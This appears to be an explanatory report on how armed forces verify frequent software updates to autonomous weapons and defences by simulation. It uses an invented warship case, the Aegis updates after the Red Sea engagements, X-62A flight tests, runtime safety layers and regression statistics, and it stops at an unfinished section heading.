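# Checking updates to autonomous military decision systems by large-scale simulation, and what such checks can miss

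## The systems, the updates and the argument from simulation

Autonomous military systems are weapons, vehicles and defences in which software makes some of the choices otherwise left to a human operator, such as where to go, what to treat as a threat and when to fire. Armed forces now revise that software while the system is in service, sometimes within days or weeks, to keep up with opponents who change their own equipment and tactics. Developers need to know whether each new version still does correctly everything that the old one did correctly. Testing every case with real ships, aircraft and ammunition would often take far longer than writing the revision, so developers run the new version through large numbers of simulated situations and compare the results with those of the old one. How much the comparison proves depends on six assumptions, any of which can be false even if the new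 version passes every simulated test.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning. The Pentagon, academics and defence contractors all divide the field differently, according to the Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The Israeli Harpy drone arguably meets this definition, since it could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s.

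A semi-autonomous weapon system may track a target, steer towards it and time its own shot, but it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A simple example is a homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft. Under the directive, a specific target group is something like a particular formation of tanks, not a whole class of targets such as every tank of a certain model.

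Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on what people allow it to do as well as on what it can do. According to Just Security, Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack mission alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage, so the drones are reportedly used as semi-autonomous weapons even though they could be used as autonomous ones. The same article describes a harder case, in which a swarm sets out to strike a particular formation of tanks and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether a tank now hiding alone still belongs to the group that the operator selected. A developer who let the swarm search more widely for stragglers could therefore move it towards the autonomous category without changing the hardware.

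The directive distinguishes operator-supervised systems within the autonomous category. These systems let an operator step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Defences that protect a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack can be operator-supervised.

These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

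### A ship, a threshold and a helicopter

The following case and its numbers are invented. A warship carries a short-range air defence system designed to counter fast anti-ship missiles. The system opens fire on an object if it is closing on the ship faster than 200 metres per second, is on a path that will bring it within a kilometre of the ship, and sends no friendly reply to the ship's identification signal. A watch officer can stop any engagement.

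Then the enemy starts to use propeller-driven attack drones that fly at 50 metres per second, and the system ignores them. The navy lowers the speed threshold from 200 to 40. The drones now meet the first condition, but so do the ship's own helicopters, which return at 60. The old threshold had protected helicopters even when their transponders (the devices that send the friendly reply) had failed, but only by accident, as no rule had been written for that purpose. With the new threshold, the system cannot distinguish a helicopter with a failed transponder from a drone, and only the watch officer can prevent an attack on it.

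The *decision logic* of a system is the rules, parameters or learned model it uses to choose actions based on what it senses. Here it consists of the three conditions and their numbers. An *update* is any change to the decision logic of a system in service. Editing one number in a data file and retraining a neural network that sorts radar tracks into birds and drones are both updates, because either can change what the system fires at.

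*Required behaviour* is what the system must do or must never do, whichever version the ship carries, such as stopping incoming missiles and never firing on a friendly aircraft. The Department of Defense would call firing on the helicopter an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. A system that never fired would avoid all such engagements, but the ship might be lost. The directive calls for systems that reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still doing their job, and it states explicitly that this does not mean never engaging.

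A *scenario* is one fully specified simulated situation: the terrain, the weather, the actors and their behaviour, and the system's state at the start. For example, a helicopter might be returning from the north at 60 metres per second in light rain, with its transponder dead and two drones ten kilometres behind it. The *scenario set* is all the scenarios developers run a version in before releasing it. A *run* is one execution of one version in one scenario, so trying both thresholds once in the helicopter scenario makes two runs. A *pass/fail check* is the rule that judges a run, such as "fail if the system fires at a friendly aircraft".

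If the old version passes that scenario and the new version fails it, the scenario is a *new failure*. The *regression* is what worked in the old version and does not work in the new one, in this case holding fire on helicopters that cannot identify themselves.

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking that it is right for its real purpose. Suppose the specification for the update reads "engage unidentified objects closing faster than 40 metres per second". A test in which the system fires at an object closing at 41 metres per second and holds fire at one closing at 39 helps to verify the update. Validation would also have to establish whether the specification is sensible for a ship that operates helicopters, which this test does not show. Simulators need both kinds of check too. Engineers verify a radar model by checking that the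 code computes their equations correctly, and they validate it by comparing its output with what a real radar shows at sea.

### Why live trials cannot keep up

A *live trial* is a test with the real system on a range, at sea or in the air. It uses the real radar and waves, so it needs no model of them. A navy that changed its software once a decade could rely heavily on live trials, but they are hard to repeat for frequent updates. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), writing with John Robert of Carnegie Mellon University, argue in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the US military now fields new software in cycles of weeks and that its capacity to test has fallen behind. Each update needs a check of the change itself and some assurance that it has not broken anything else. The second part grows burdensome because in principle it covers everything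 the system already did.

The number of changes may well increase. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 promotes AI-assisted programming as a way to deliver software faster, according to MeriTalk's trade-press report *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These requirements help with quality but don't add time at test ranges.

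Cost and time are the most obvious limits on live trials. Exercises that stress several services' systems together are expensive and hard to organise, and Schmidt and Guertin report that planners often cut them to save money or keep to a schedule. Test ranges were also not designed for drone swarms or continually changing software. Citing the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, the paper adds that some tests may be physically impossible. Others are too dangerous, and the F-35 fighter programme built its Joint Simulation Environment partly to examine combat situations that nobody could stage safely or affordably on an open range.

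Schmidt and Guertin have each headed the Pentagon's office for independent operational testing, and they object in their paper to recent cuts there, so they are hardly neutral about whether more testing is needed. Their claim about pace is a judgement by well-placed insiders, based on cases and experience. They do not compare the number of updates with the number of available test days.

For the invented ship, though, simple arithmetic supports the same point. Six directions of approach, five speeds, four sea states, three sizes of drone attack, and a transponder that either works or does not give 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720 combinations. At four live trials a day, testing each combination once would take 180 days, and the drones are attacking now. A simulator that needed a minute for each would finish in twelve hours. The most important combination, a crewed helicopter with a dead transponder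 flying towards a loaded gun, is also one that no responsible officer would stage. The navy could use an uncrewed target or disconnect the gun, but the test would then differ slightly from the real event.

The case for simulation is strong, and US policy already favours it. The directive calls for automated tools such as modelling and simulation, wherever feasible, when a system changes after its initial operational testing. But a simulator can itself go wrong. The programme behind the Joint Simulation Environment underestimated the work, abandoned its first design and started again. The second attempt succeeded, and Schmidt and Guertin treat it as a standard for others, but it came into use only after the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft. The faults testers then found could be corrected, but they cost more to fix than they would have earlier. Schmidt and Guertin also warn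 that small modelling errors can produce good results in simulation that do not hold in combat, and that much of the automation needed for realistic testing is still at the prototype stage. They want thousands of virtual trials alongside live ones, and they reject the idea that virtual trials could replace live ones.

### The argument in six premises

Suppose the navy tests the lowered threshold on its scenario set and the new version passes. The argument from this result to a conclusion about the ship at sea goes as follows.

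1. The version tested is the version installed.
2. The pass/fail checks capture the required behaviour.
3. There were enough runs for the failure rate claimed.
4. The simulator's verdicts match reality.
5. The scenario set covers the conditions the system will meet.
6. Opponents go on behaving as modelled after release.

Therefore the update preserves required behaviour in operation.

The conclusion holds only up to the failure rate named in premise 3, since no finite number of passed runs shows that a failure can never happen. If a premise is false, the passed runs no longer support the conclusion about what will happen at sea, and the navy lacks the reason for confidence that it thinks it has. A false premise doesn't prove that the update is harmful, though, because the ship may sail for years with the new threshold and never meet a helicopter whose transponder has failed.

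Premises 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. A simulator can be accurate in every scenario it contains but omit the one that matters, or it can include that scenario and still get the outcome wrong. More runs fix neither problem. For example, if a scenario uses a faulty radar model, every repetition will contain the same fault.

On the invented ship, an error could arise before any simulation is run. The developers may have tested the new threshold with identification software that queries an aircraft three times before giving up, while the ship still carries an older release that queries only once (premise 1). A helicopter that misses the first query would be safe in every simulated run, but at sea it would be in danger because the ship would not query it again.

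The developers may also test the right software but judge it by the wrong rule. If the check fails a run only when a missile or drone hits the ship, it will pass a run in which the system shoots down two drones and a friendly helicopter (premise 2). The simulator's logs would contain evidence of the regression, but the summary would list the run as a success.

The number of runs matters even when the check is good. Suppose the new version fires on a friendly helicopter in one of every thousand helicopter runs, and the navy makes 200 such runs, each an independent draw. The chance of seeing no failure is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 per cent. The navy should therefore expect a clean result, and that result would not justify claiming that the true rate is below one in a thousand (premise 3).

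The simulator may also assume that every working transponder's reply reaches the ship. On the real ship, the mast blocks the signal from certain directions, so a helicopter approaching from one of them appears unidentified even though no equipment has failed (premise 4). The scenario set may include only the ship's own helicopters, and so omit an allied helicopter that brings in a casualty during a drone attack and replies with a code the ship's crew has not loaded (premise 5).

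Finally, all of this may hold on the day of release but not a month later. The enemy notices that the ship now shoots at slow aircraft that do not identify themselves, and starts to jam the identification signal whenever helicopters are returning (premise 6). Under the old threshold, jamming would not have put a helicopter at risk from its own ship, because the helicopter was too slow to trigger the system. The tactic is a response to the update, so when the developers were writing their scenarios, the enemy had no reason to use it and the navy had no record of it.

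## How decision logic is changed during operations

In the invented warship example, the navy changed one number. Armed forces also revise rules, program code and trained models, and on some uncrewed aircraft they can replace the program that decides how to carry out the mission with another company's. US rules require autonomous weapons to be quickly reprogrammable, and in Ukraine each side keeps revising its drones to overcome the other's countermeasures. Who can make a change, how long it takes and how much behaviour it affects depend on which part of the decision logic is changed.

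### Five kinds of update

The simplest update changes a threshold or some other entry in a data file. Crews can make some of these changes themselves, and entering a new number takes minutes once they know what it should be. Navy Times (2024) quoted Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, whose command develops tactics for the US Navy's surface ships, on how ships in the Red Sea tuned their systems to their opponent, for example by concentrating on certain speeds. Although a new number cannot give a system a new ability, it can extend an existing one to a whole class of objects, which is how the lowered threshold put helicopters at risk.

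Operators can do more where the developers have given them conditions and actions to combine into rules. An officer might set an air defence system to fire without approval at anything that crosses a certain line from the east, and to request approval everywhere else. Writing such rules could take a staff an afternoon. At the Gray Flag exercise in California in September 2026, US Navy personnel assembled a plan of what an MQ-20 Avenger drone would do and when, sent it to the aircraft and watched it being carried out (Ceder, 2026). That plan covered a single mission, whereas a set of rules may stay in force for months. Even if each rule works as tested, operators may combine the rules in a way that nobody has tested. Ten rules that operators can switch on or off make 1,024 possible rule sets, and the developers cannot know in advance which one a ship will use.

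Only developers with the source code can rewrite the program itself, and they can make it do anything the hardware allows. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) includes the logic that enforces rules of engagement among the things software can change without new equipment. The Navy and its contractor Lockheed Martin work on the code for Aegis, the system that links radar, computers and weapons on US destroyers and cruisers. Their fixes after the Red Sea engagements took between two weeks and three months to reach ships, according to a Navy captain cited in Aviation Week (2024).

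A trained model, such as a neural network that recognises targets, changes when developers train it again on new data. Sofia and colleagues say updates take hours for AI models and weeks to months for ordinary patches, but these are round figures from a position paper by Germany's defence ministry and industry associations. A first model takes longer, and engineers at Honeywell spent three months training and deploying their own model for detecting and tracking targets, according to a company statement that the Military Times reporter Terrill summarised. Retraining can change millions of the model's internal numbers, called weights, at once, and nobody chooses which cases the model will then handle differently. A reviewer can often guess what an edited line of code will affect but can't do the same by comparing two sets of weights, so developers have to run both versions to find the differences.

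The largest update replaces the whole mission autonomy, the software that decides how an uncrewed vehicle carries out its task, as distinct from the software that keeps it flying. The new module may come from a company that had no part in building the vehicle. Even by the sellers' account, fitting one to an aircraft takes weeks. Shield AI, a Californian firm, and Honeywell said jointly that Shield AI's Hivemind software had brought Honeywell's team to a first autonomous flight in six weeks, compared with an estimated 54 without it. Both companies benefit from that comparison, and the 54-week estimate was not tested.

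The quickest changes are not always the smallest. Crews and operators can act fastest, but they usually have no set of scenarios for testing a change before they rely on it.

### From an engagement to a new version of Aegis

The US Navy's work on Aegis since October 2023 shows how an event at sea leads to new software. On 19 October the destroyer USS Carney shot down three land-attack cruise missiles launched from Yemen, and Marks's command set up a round-the-clock watch to support the ships. Crews sent back their own account of each engagement, which Marks called a storyboard, and recordings from their radars, sensors and combat systems. Retrieving and analysing this data took about 40 days after the first engagement. By January 2025 it took 48 hours, plus a few more for final checks, according to an admiral quoted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a campaign group. The Navy no longer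 had to send physical tapes around the world.

Specialists from several Navy centres, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Lockheed Martin then searched the data for causes. If a ship detects a drone too late, the fault may lie in a badly set radar, a poor tactic or the software, and each needs a different remedy. Atmospheric conditions over the Red Sea make radar difficult to use, and Marks said that some of the lessons concerned basics such as how crews set up their radars. Such advice could be sent directly to the ships. If developers mistakenly blame the software for a badly set radar, they may write a change that passes every test but does not fix the problem.

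When the software did need changing, the Navy and Lockheed Martin used a process called Aegis Speed to Capability, which lets them issue small changes without waiting for the next baseline, the Navy's word for a major numbered release. By March 2024, some ships in the region had updates that helped them counter drones. Marks called these updates very successful but would not describe them, for security reasons. The Navy used its feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, about once every eight days, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). That count includes tactical updates as well as software updates, so the software probably changed less often. WHRO, a Virginia broadcaster, found that Navy programmers were also constantly revising the software of ships' other defensive weapons, which include a computer-assisted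 Gatling gun.

Updates go through simulation before release. The team also uses the recorded engagements to correct its simulation models of Aegis and the threats. Officials then read the results and decide whether to release the update. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the Navy's programme office for integrated warfare systems, said in April 2026 that automated testing and virtualized systems give his office the data to judge whether an update is ready for a deployed ship, as Taylor reported in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (2026). Dickinson said that the Navy had fielded new counter-drone software in this way without compromising safety. Because he is responsible for the programme, his statements are not independent evidence.

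Installing an update on an older Aegis ship takes weeks, and the ship is offline throughout. Since June 2023, the destroyer USS Winston S. Churchill has run a virtualized Aegis, whose software runs on generic servers instead of purpose-built hardware. By that December, the Navy had completed one update of the virtualized system in days and had sent one to the Churchill over the air (C4ISRNET, 2023). *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software*, a later Breaking Defense article by two Navy Department officials, says such updates now reach combat systems on ships at sea. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, claims in *Aegis Leads the Way* that the time to produce an update will fall from months to days and eventually hours. The Navy captain gave a longer time of two weeks to three months. For full baselines, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a round of updates and certification every six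 months.

A ship can also try new code before depending on it. The Aegis Virtual Twin is a second copy of the combat system that receives the ship's live sensor data. Rear Admiral Seiko Okano, Dickinson's predecessor, said the new code would run on it in the background while the existing code kept defending the ship, until there was enough evidence to switch over. This exposes the new version to real weather and traffic, which no simulator reproduces perfectly. But the new version never acts, so the trial can't show what its actions would lead to. If it decides to fire at a drone that the existing version ignores, the drone flies on, and the twin spends the rest of the encounter processing events that firing might have prevented. According to the Alliance, it is not publicly known how widely the Navy used the twin in the Red Sea.

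In a staged release, a few systems receive the update first and the others follow only if those few behave as required. The Abraham Lincoln carrier strike group tested changes to the Aegis software before the Navy sent them to ships already in the Middle East. The Navy then added the changes to the baselines for the whole fleet. The second stage was ships under attack, because they needed the changes most, whereas a phone manufacturer would probably start with the customers who had least to lose. The Navy's choice may well have been right, but any fault that the strike group missed would have appeared first in combat.

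If an update goes wrong, the crew may want to restore the old version. The ship then needs an intact copy, the matching data files and a quick way to switch. Running two versions side by side should make this easier. But restoring the old version also restores its weakness. On the invented ship, returning to the threshold of 200 metres per second would protect the helicopters but leave the drones unopposed. Somebody must also notice the fault first. A crew will soon replace a version that keeps crashing, but one that misjudges only helicopters with dead transponders could run for a year without anyone noticing.

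### How the installed version can differ from the tested one

The first premise of the argument, that the version tested is the version installed, can fail even if the ship receives a perfect copy of the tested file, for example because the ship's equipment is configured differently. Suppose the developers test the threshold of 40 with the radar set for calm air over the open ocean, but the crew has raised the radar's sensitivity to cope with local conditions. The radar now reports false objects that seem to move at 60 or 80 metres per second. The system ignored such slow objects under the old threshold, but it may fire at them under the new one.

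Hardware also differs between ships of the same class. The radar on the newest Arleigh Burke destroyers has 37 modules in each of its four faces, while the variant for older ships has 24, according to Fabey in *As upgraded DDG conducts combat against Iran, Pentagon calls for more testing*. By the standard radar equation, detection range rises with the number of modules to the power of three quarters, because each extra module adds transmitted power, tightens the beam and catches more of the echo. Other things being equal, the smaller radar would detect the same target at (24/37)^0.75, or about 72 per cent, of the distance. On a ship with the smaller radar, an update that developers had tuned on the larger one would therefore have less time to act, except perhaps against missiles just above the waves, where the horizon may limit detection more than the radar does.

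Several releases of Aegis are in service at once. The Pentagon's office for independent operational testing, DOT&E, lists six planned deliveries within one build, and a separate baseline for ships with the newer radar. In *Aegis Modernization Program*, part of its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E said it had too little data to determine the operational effectiveness of either the build or the baseline. It judged one package, CP 22-1, unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability. The Navy does not expect to accredit the simulation suite for the newest baseline until fiscal 2028. The previous year's edition of *Aegis Modernization Program* describes a flight test in March 2024, the month in which Marks praised the Red Sea updates. Problems with the radar and the Aegis weapon system during the test kept testers from collecting much of the data they had hoped for on the newest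 baseline. These findings do not contradict Marks, who was talking about particular changes against drones on particular ships, but they do mean that success on one variant is weak evidence about another.

An update can also reach only some of the ships in a group, even though they share radar tracks over a network. Schmidt and Guertin mention an experiment in Project Overmatch, a US Navy networking effort, in which over-the-air delivery was quick but checking that everything still worked together at scale was slow. A single ship can also run a mix of old and new software. Lockheed Martin is dividing Aegis into small services that the Navy can update separately. If six services each exist in an old and a new version, a ship could be running any of 64 combinations, and the developers may have tested only two. The Patriot air defence system had a related fault in 1991, when a timing correction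 had reached only some parts of its code.

A ship can easily check part of this premise by computing a digital fingerprint of every installed file, settings included, and comparing it with the fingerprints from the tested version. This catches a stale data file or a missed service, but not a different radar or a worn component. Trials on the ship can catch some of these hardware problems. The Navy spent months checking that the Churchill's virtualized Aegis behaved at sea as it had in tests ashore, and NAVSEA's *Virtualized Combat System Completes Critical Navy First* (2024) reports that the ship then intercepted an air target with a missile. One interception shows that the whole chain can work on that ship, but not how often it will.

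### Daily changes on a fighter

Developers changed software much faster on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in a programme called Air Combat Evolution to find out whether machine-learning programs, called agents, could fly a real fighter. In the first flights, in December 2022, four organisations flew different algorithms on the aircraft over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights and had flown dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

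Over those 21 flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force news release. That averages about 4,800 lines a flight. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* adds that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily during three test periods. These figures are a better measure of work than of change in behaviour, because editing thousands of lines may not affect an aircraft's actions, while changing a single number can. A neural network's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which are not written as lines of code.

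*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the teams worked up to live flight in stages. They first ran their software against a simulated aircraft, then with real hardware connected to the simulation, and then in flight. Agents send commands to the X-62A as they would to the simulated aircraft, so developers could move an agent from simulator to jet with little rewriting, which helps to keep the tested and installed versions the same. The aircraft's response could still differ from the simulation. DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems on the first flights but some differences from the simulated results, which he had expected.

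Such rapid change was acceptable only with protections that an uncrewed weapon in service would lack. The weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot in the X-62A could switch the agent off, though none had to during the dogfights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* also notes that the aircraft has no provision for real-world sensors, contested conditions or uncooperative opponents. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said in the programme's video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. The flights therefore show that a skilled team can revise an agent daily without losing the aircraft, but they offer little evidence of how daily revisions would affect an agent's choice of targets in combat.

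### Exchanging the whole module

Four teams could use the X-62A because their software all connected to it in the same way. The US Navy wants many aircraft to share a common set of interfaces between mission autonomy and vehicle, which it calls the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. The Navy could then, in principle, replace one company's module with another's without rebuilding the aircraft.

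On 11 December 2025 the Navy flew two BQM-177A target drones off California with Shield AI's Hivemind in control, using A-GRA interfaces. A simulated F/A-18 led the drones and assigned them patrol areas to defend, and they responded when simulated enemy aircraft approached (Southern Maryland News Net). The project had taken 16 months. On 20 March 2026 two RQ-23A TigerShark drones flew a patrol using software from the Boston company Autonodyne on a government-owned architecture (Autonodyne, 2026).

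These flights show that modules from different companies can control aircraft through government interfaces. Because the companies flew different aircraft on different tasks, the flights do not show that one module can replace another without loss. The published accounts also do not describe any exchange of modules in the air.

Replacing a decision module in flight would be harder to check than replacing it on the ground. The new module would take over in a situation it had not created. The aircraft might be banking, with half its fuel left and its patrol partly finished, and a second drone might still be running software designed for the old module's behaviour. Because a scenario includes the system's starting state, developers would need scenarios that begin mid-mission. To test a replacement at every minute of ten one-hour missions, they would need 600 runs instead of ten.

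### A fixed layer beneath the changeable one

Loading new mission autonomy so freely makes sense only if something else keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground. Designers therefore separate the changeable module from a fixed safety layer. The module requests a command, and the layer passes it on, alters it or replaces it. On Autonodyne's drones, one product planned the mission and another performed all safety-critical checks. The company says this separation makes development faster and cheaper, but it published no figures to support the claim.

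The simplest form of the layer is a switch. The F-16's ground collision system predicts the flight path and, if the path meets the ground, takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a smoother kind, called Guardrails, which they tested on the X-62A in September 2024.

Guardrails needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a backup manoeuvre and a safety function *h*, which is zero or more whenever the aircraft is within its limits. For a floor of 18,700 feet, *h* is the altitude minus 18,700. The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. A positive *h* is not enough for safety, since an aircraft diving steeply at 19,000 feet is above the floor but may be unable to stay there. The layer therefore predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now and lasted for a time *T*, and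 calculates a margin *m*:

m = the smaller of (a) the lowest value of *h* along the predicted path and (b) the value of a second function, *h_b*, at the end of it.

The second function is zero or more in states from which the backup manoeuvre can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. If *m* is at least zero, there is still a safe way out. The layer then mixes the two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × command requested + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βm).

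The constant β sets how early the layer begins to intervene. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the request passes almost unchanged. When the margin reaches 0, λ is 1 and the backup takes over completely. For example, suppose β is 1, the agent requests a 3 g pull (three times the force of gravity), and the backup commands 1 g. The layer sends 2.9 g at a margin of 3, 2.3 g at a margin of 1, and 1 g at a margin of 0.

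Singletary and colleagues completed 14 tests over five flights, in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot demanded far more than the permitted 4 g, and the measured force exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The mathematical guarantee that the force stays within the limit applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind, so the real aircraft needs some margin for error.

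A human flew all these tests. The evidence for a learned controller comes from simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related safety layer kept a neural network within its limits on a detailed model of the X-62A. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), the planners of an earlier flight test of a neural network did not want to depend on such a layer alone, so they also required a safety pilot and a simulation of every flight scenario beforehand.

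The design makes updates easier to check because its guarantee does not depend on which module makes the requests. If a new agent would dive through the floor once in 10,000 flights, a few hundred simulated runs would probably miss the fault, but the fixed layer should still stop the dive. For each new version, the developers have to show that the layer is unchanged and correctly installed, but they don't have to prove again that the aircraft respects its floor, ceiling and boundaries. They can spend most of their runs testing how well the new module does its job.

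The guarantee does have one mathematical condition: the module's requested command must not jump when the aircraft's state changes very slightly. A rule that turns left at a bearing of 89.9 degrees and right at 90 breaks this condition, so the proof might not cover a new module even if nobody has changed the layer. A new module can also stay within every limit but perform worse than the old one, for instance by flying so close to the boundary that the layer repeatedly turns the aircraft away from its patrol.

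The more serious weakness is that limits on height, speed and area don't prevent attacks on the wrong target. A drone may attack an ambulance instead of an armoured vehicle while flying at a permitted height and speed, well inside the permitted area. The margin stays large, λ stays near zero, and the layer lets every command through. Designers can't easily add a limit on targets. An aircraft measures its own altitude and position with instruments, but recognising an ambulance takes a classifier, probably a trained one. That classifier would need updating whenever the enemy changed its vehicles or their appearance, so the layer would no longer be fixed.

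A fixed layer can still restrict where and when a weapon fires, and The War Zone lists controls on the use of weapons among the X-62A's safety features. On the invented ship, a permanent rule could forbid the system from firing into the helicopters' return corridor. That would protect a helicopter with a dead transponder while it stayed in the corridor, but also any drone that followed it in.

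## What it means for an update to preserve required behaviour

A fixed safety layer cannot check the choice of targets, so developers have to compare what the old and new versions do in simulated runs and decide whether the differences are acceptable. That decision depends on what they mean by "preserve", which has at least four meanings, and an update can satisfy one and fail another.

### Four meanings of "preserve"

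In the most literal sense, an update preserves required behaviour if the new version gives the same commands at the same moments as the old one in the same scenario. This standard suits a change that should not affect decisions. For example, when the US Navy moved Aegis from purpose-built hardware to generic servers, it had reason to treat any difference in the choice of targets as a mistake. Even then, developers need some tolerance, because a faster computer may issue a command a few milliseconds earlier without changing anything that matters.

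A much weaker requirement is that the new version fail no more scenarios in total than the old one. This total is easy to report, but it does not show which scenarios fail.

Developers can instead require that an update cause no new failures in any scenario. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), researchers have built this requirement into model training by constraining the share of new failures to be zero or below a fixed maximum.

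The last meaning is that the new version does nothing on a fixed list of prohibited actions, such as firing at a friendly aircraft, regardless of what the old version did. This meaning is the closest to the US requirement that a change must not degrade critical safety features.

If the new version's outputs are identical to the old version's, it has no new failures, and if it has no new failures, its average on that scenario set is no worse. But neither condition guarantees that the prohibitions hold. If the old version shot at friendly aircraft in some scenarios, a new version that does the same in those scenarios has no new failures. A version that respects every prohibition may also fail in other ways, for instance by letting more drones through.

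For a bug fix, "no new failure" is usually the right standard. If the ship's system loses track of a missile whenever its path crosses another object's, a fix should change the system's behaviour only when paths cross, and only for the better. Developers can therefore demand identical outputs in all other scenarios and no new failures anywhere. They must also check that the fix has removed the fault rather than moved it. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a way to do this for self-driving software. The method starts from one failure, identifies its cause and generates a family of related scenarios for engineers to rerun after an update. It distinguishes a return of the original cause from an unrelated failure that looks the same. For the ship, the family might contain crossings at many angles and distances. A missile that got through because the gun had run out of ammunition would not count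 against the fix.

A deliberate change of tactics needs a different standard. The navy lowered the speed threshold so that the system would fire at drones it used to ignore. The update was meant to change the system's outputs, so a test for identical outputs would reject it if it worked.

"No new failure" can also be too strict for such a change. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Pentagon, gives the example of a radar that detects ground vehicles by their speed. Wind can cause false alarms. Raising the speed threshold reduces them, but the radar then misses more slow vehicles. No threshold avoids both errors, so moving it in either direction is likely to create new failures of one kind. A list of prohibitions suits this kind of update better, as long as people also review the other new failures and decide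 which are worth accepting. Sparrow and colleagues want planners to list what a system must not do, along with the probability and consequences of each undesirable action.

### Fifty new failures behind a better average

Suppose the navy runs both versions on the same 10,000 scenarios. The old version fails 100 of them and the new one fails 80, including 30 that the old version also fails.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
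|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,850 | 50 |
| Old version fails | 70 | 30 |

The update has repaired 70 failures and introduced 50, so the failure rate has dropped from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, and the navy could truthfully announce a fifth fewer failures. But if the repaired failures were missed drones and the new ones are shots at friendly aircraft, the update has not preserved the required behaviour.

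The total is misleading because it counts a missed drone and a shot at a helicopter as equally bad. The navy could weight them differently. If all 100 of the old failures were missed drones, the update would make things worse if one shot at a friendly aircraft counted for more than 1.4 missed drones (70 divided by 50). Few officers would choose a weight that low, but someone has to choose one, and statistics can't determine what it should be.

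Machine learning researchers call new failures negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) sorted image classifiers' results into the same four categories as the table and defined the negative flip rate as the number of new failures divided by the number of all cases. Here that is 50/10,000, or 0.5 per cent. Some later work divides by only the cases that the old version got right. That makes almost no difference here, but if the old version had passed only 1,000 of the 10,000 scenarios, the same 50 new failures would give a rate of 0.5 per cent by the first definition and 5 per cent by the second.

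The navy may also ask whether the better average is real or just luck in the choice of scenarios. A paired significance test, known as McNemar's test, can help to answer this. It sets aside the 9,880 scenarios in which both versions got the same result, because they do not help to show which version is better. If the two versions were equally good on average, each of the other 120 scenarios would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The test compares the actual difference with the typical size of a chance difference:

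z = (70 − 50) / √(70 + 50) = 20 / 10.95 ≈ 1.8

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 7 per cent of the time. The usual standard is at most 5 per cent, which requires a z of at least 1.96. By that standard, the navy can't claim that even the average has improved. If it ignored the pairing and treated the results as two unrelated sets of 10,000 runs, z would be only about 1.5.

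Even a statistically significant improvement would not make the update acceptable. With 12,000 scenarios and the same proportions, there would be 84 repairs and 60 new failures, and z would be 2. The navy could then call the new version significantly better on average, although it had fired at friendly aircraft in 60 scenarios that the old version passed. The original 50 new failures are still violations, even though the overall result was not significant. Each is a recorded run in which the system did something it must never do, and a single confirmed case breaches a prohibition.

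### New failures in updated learned models

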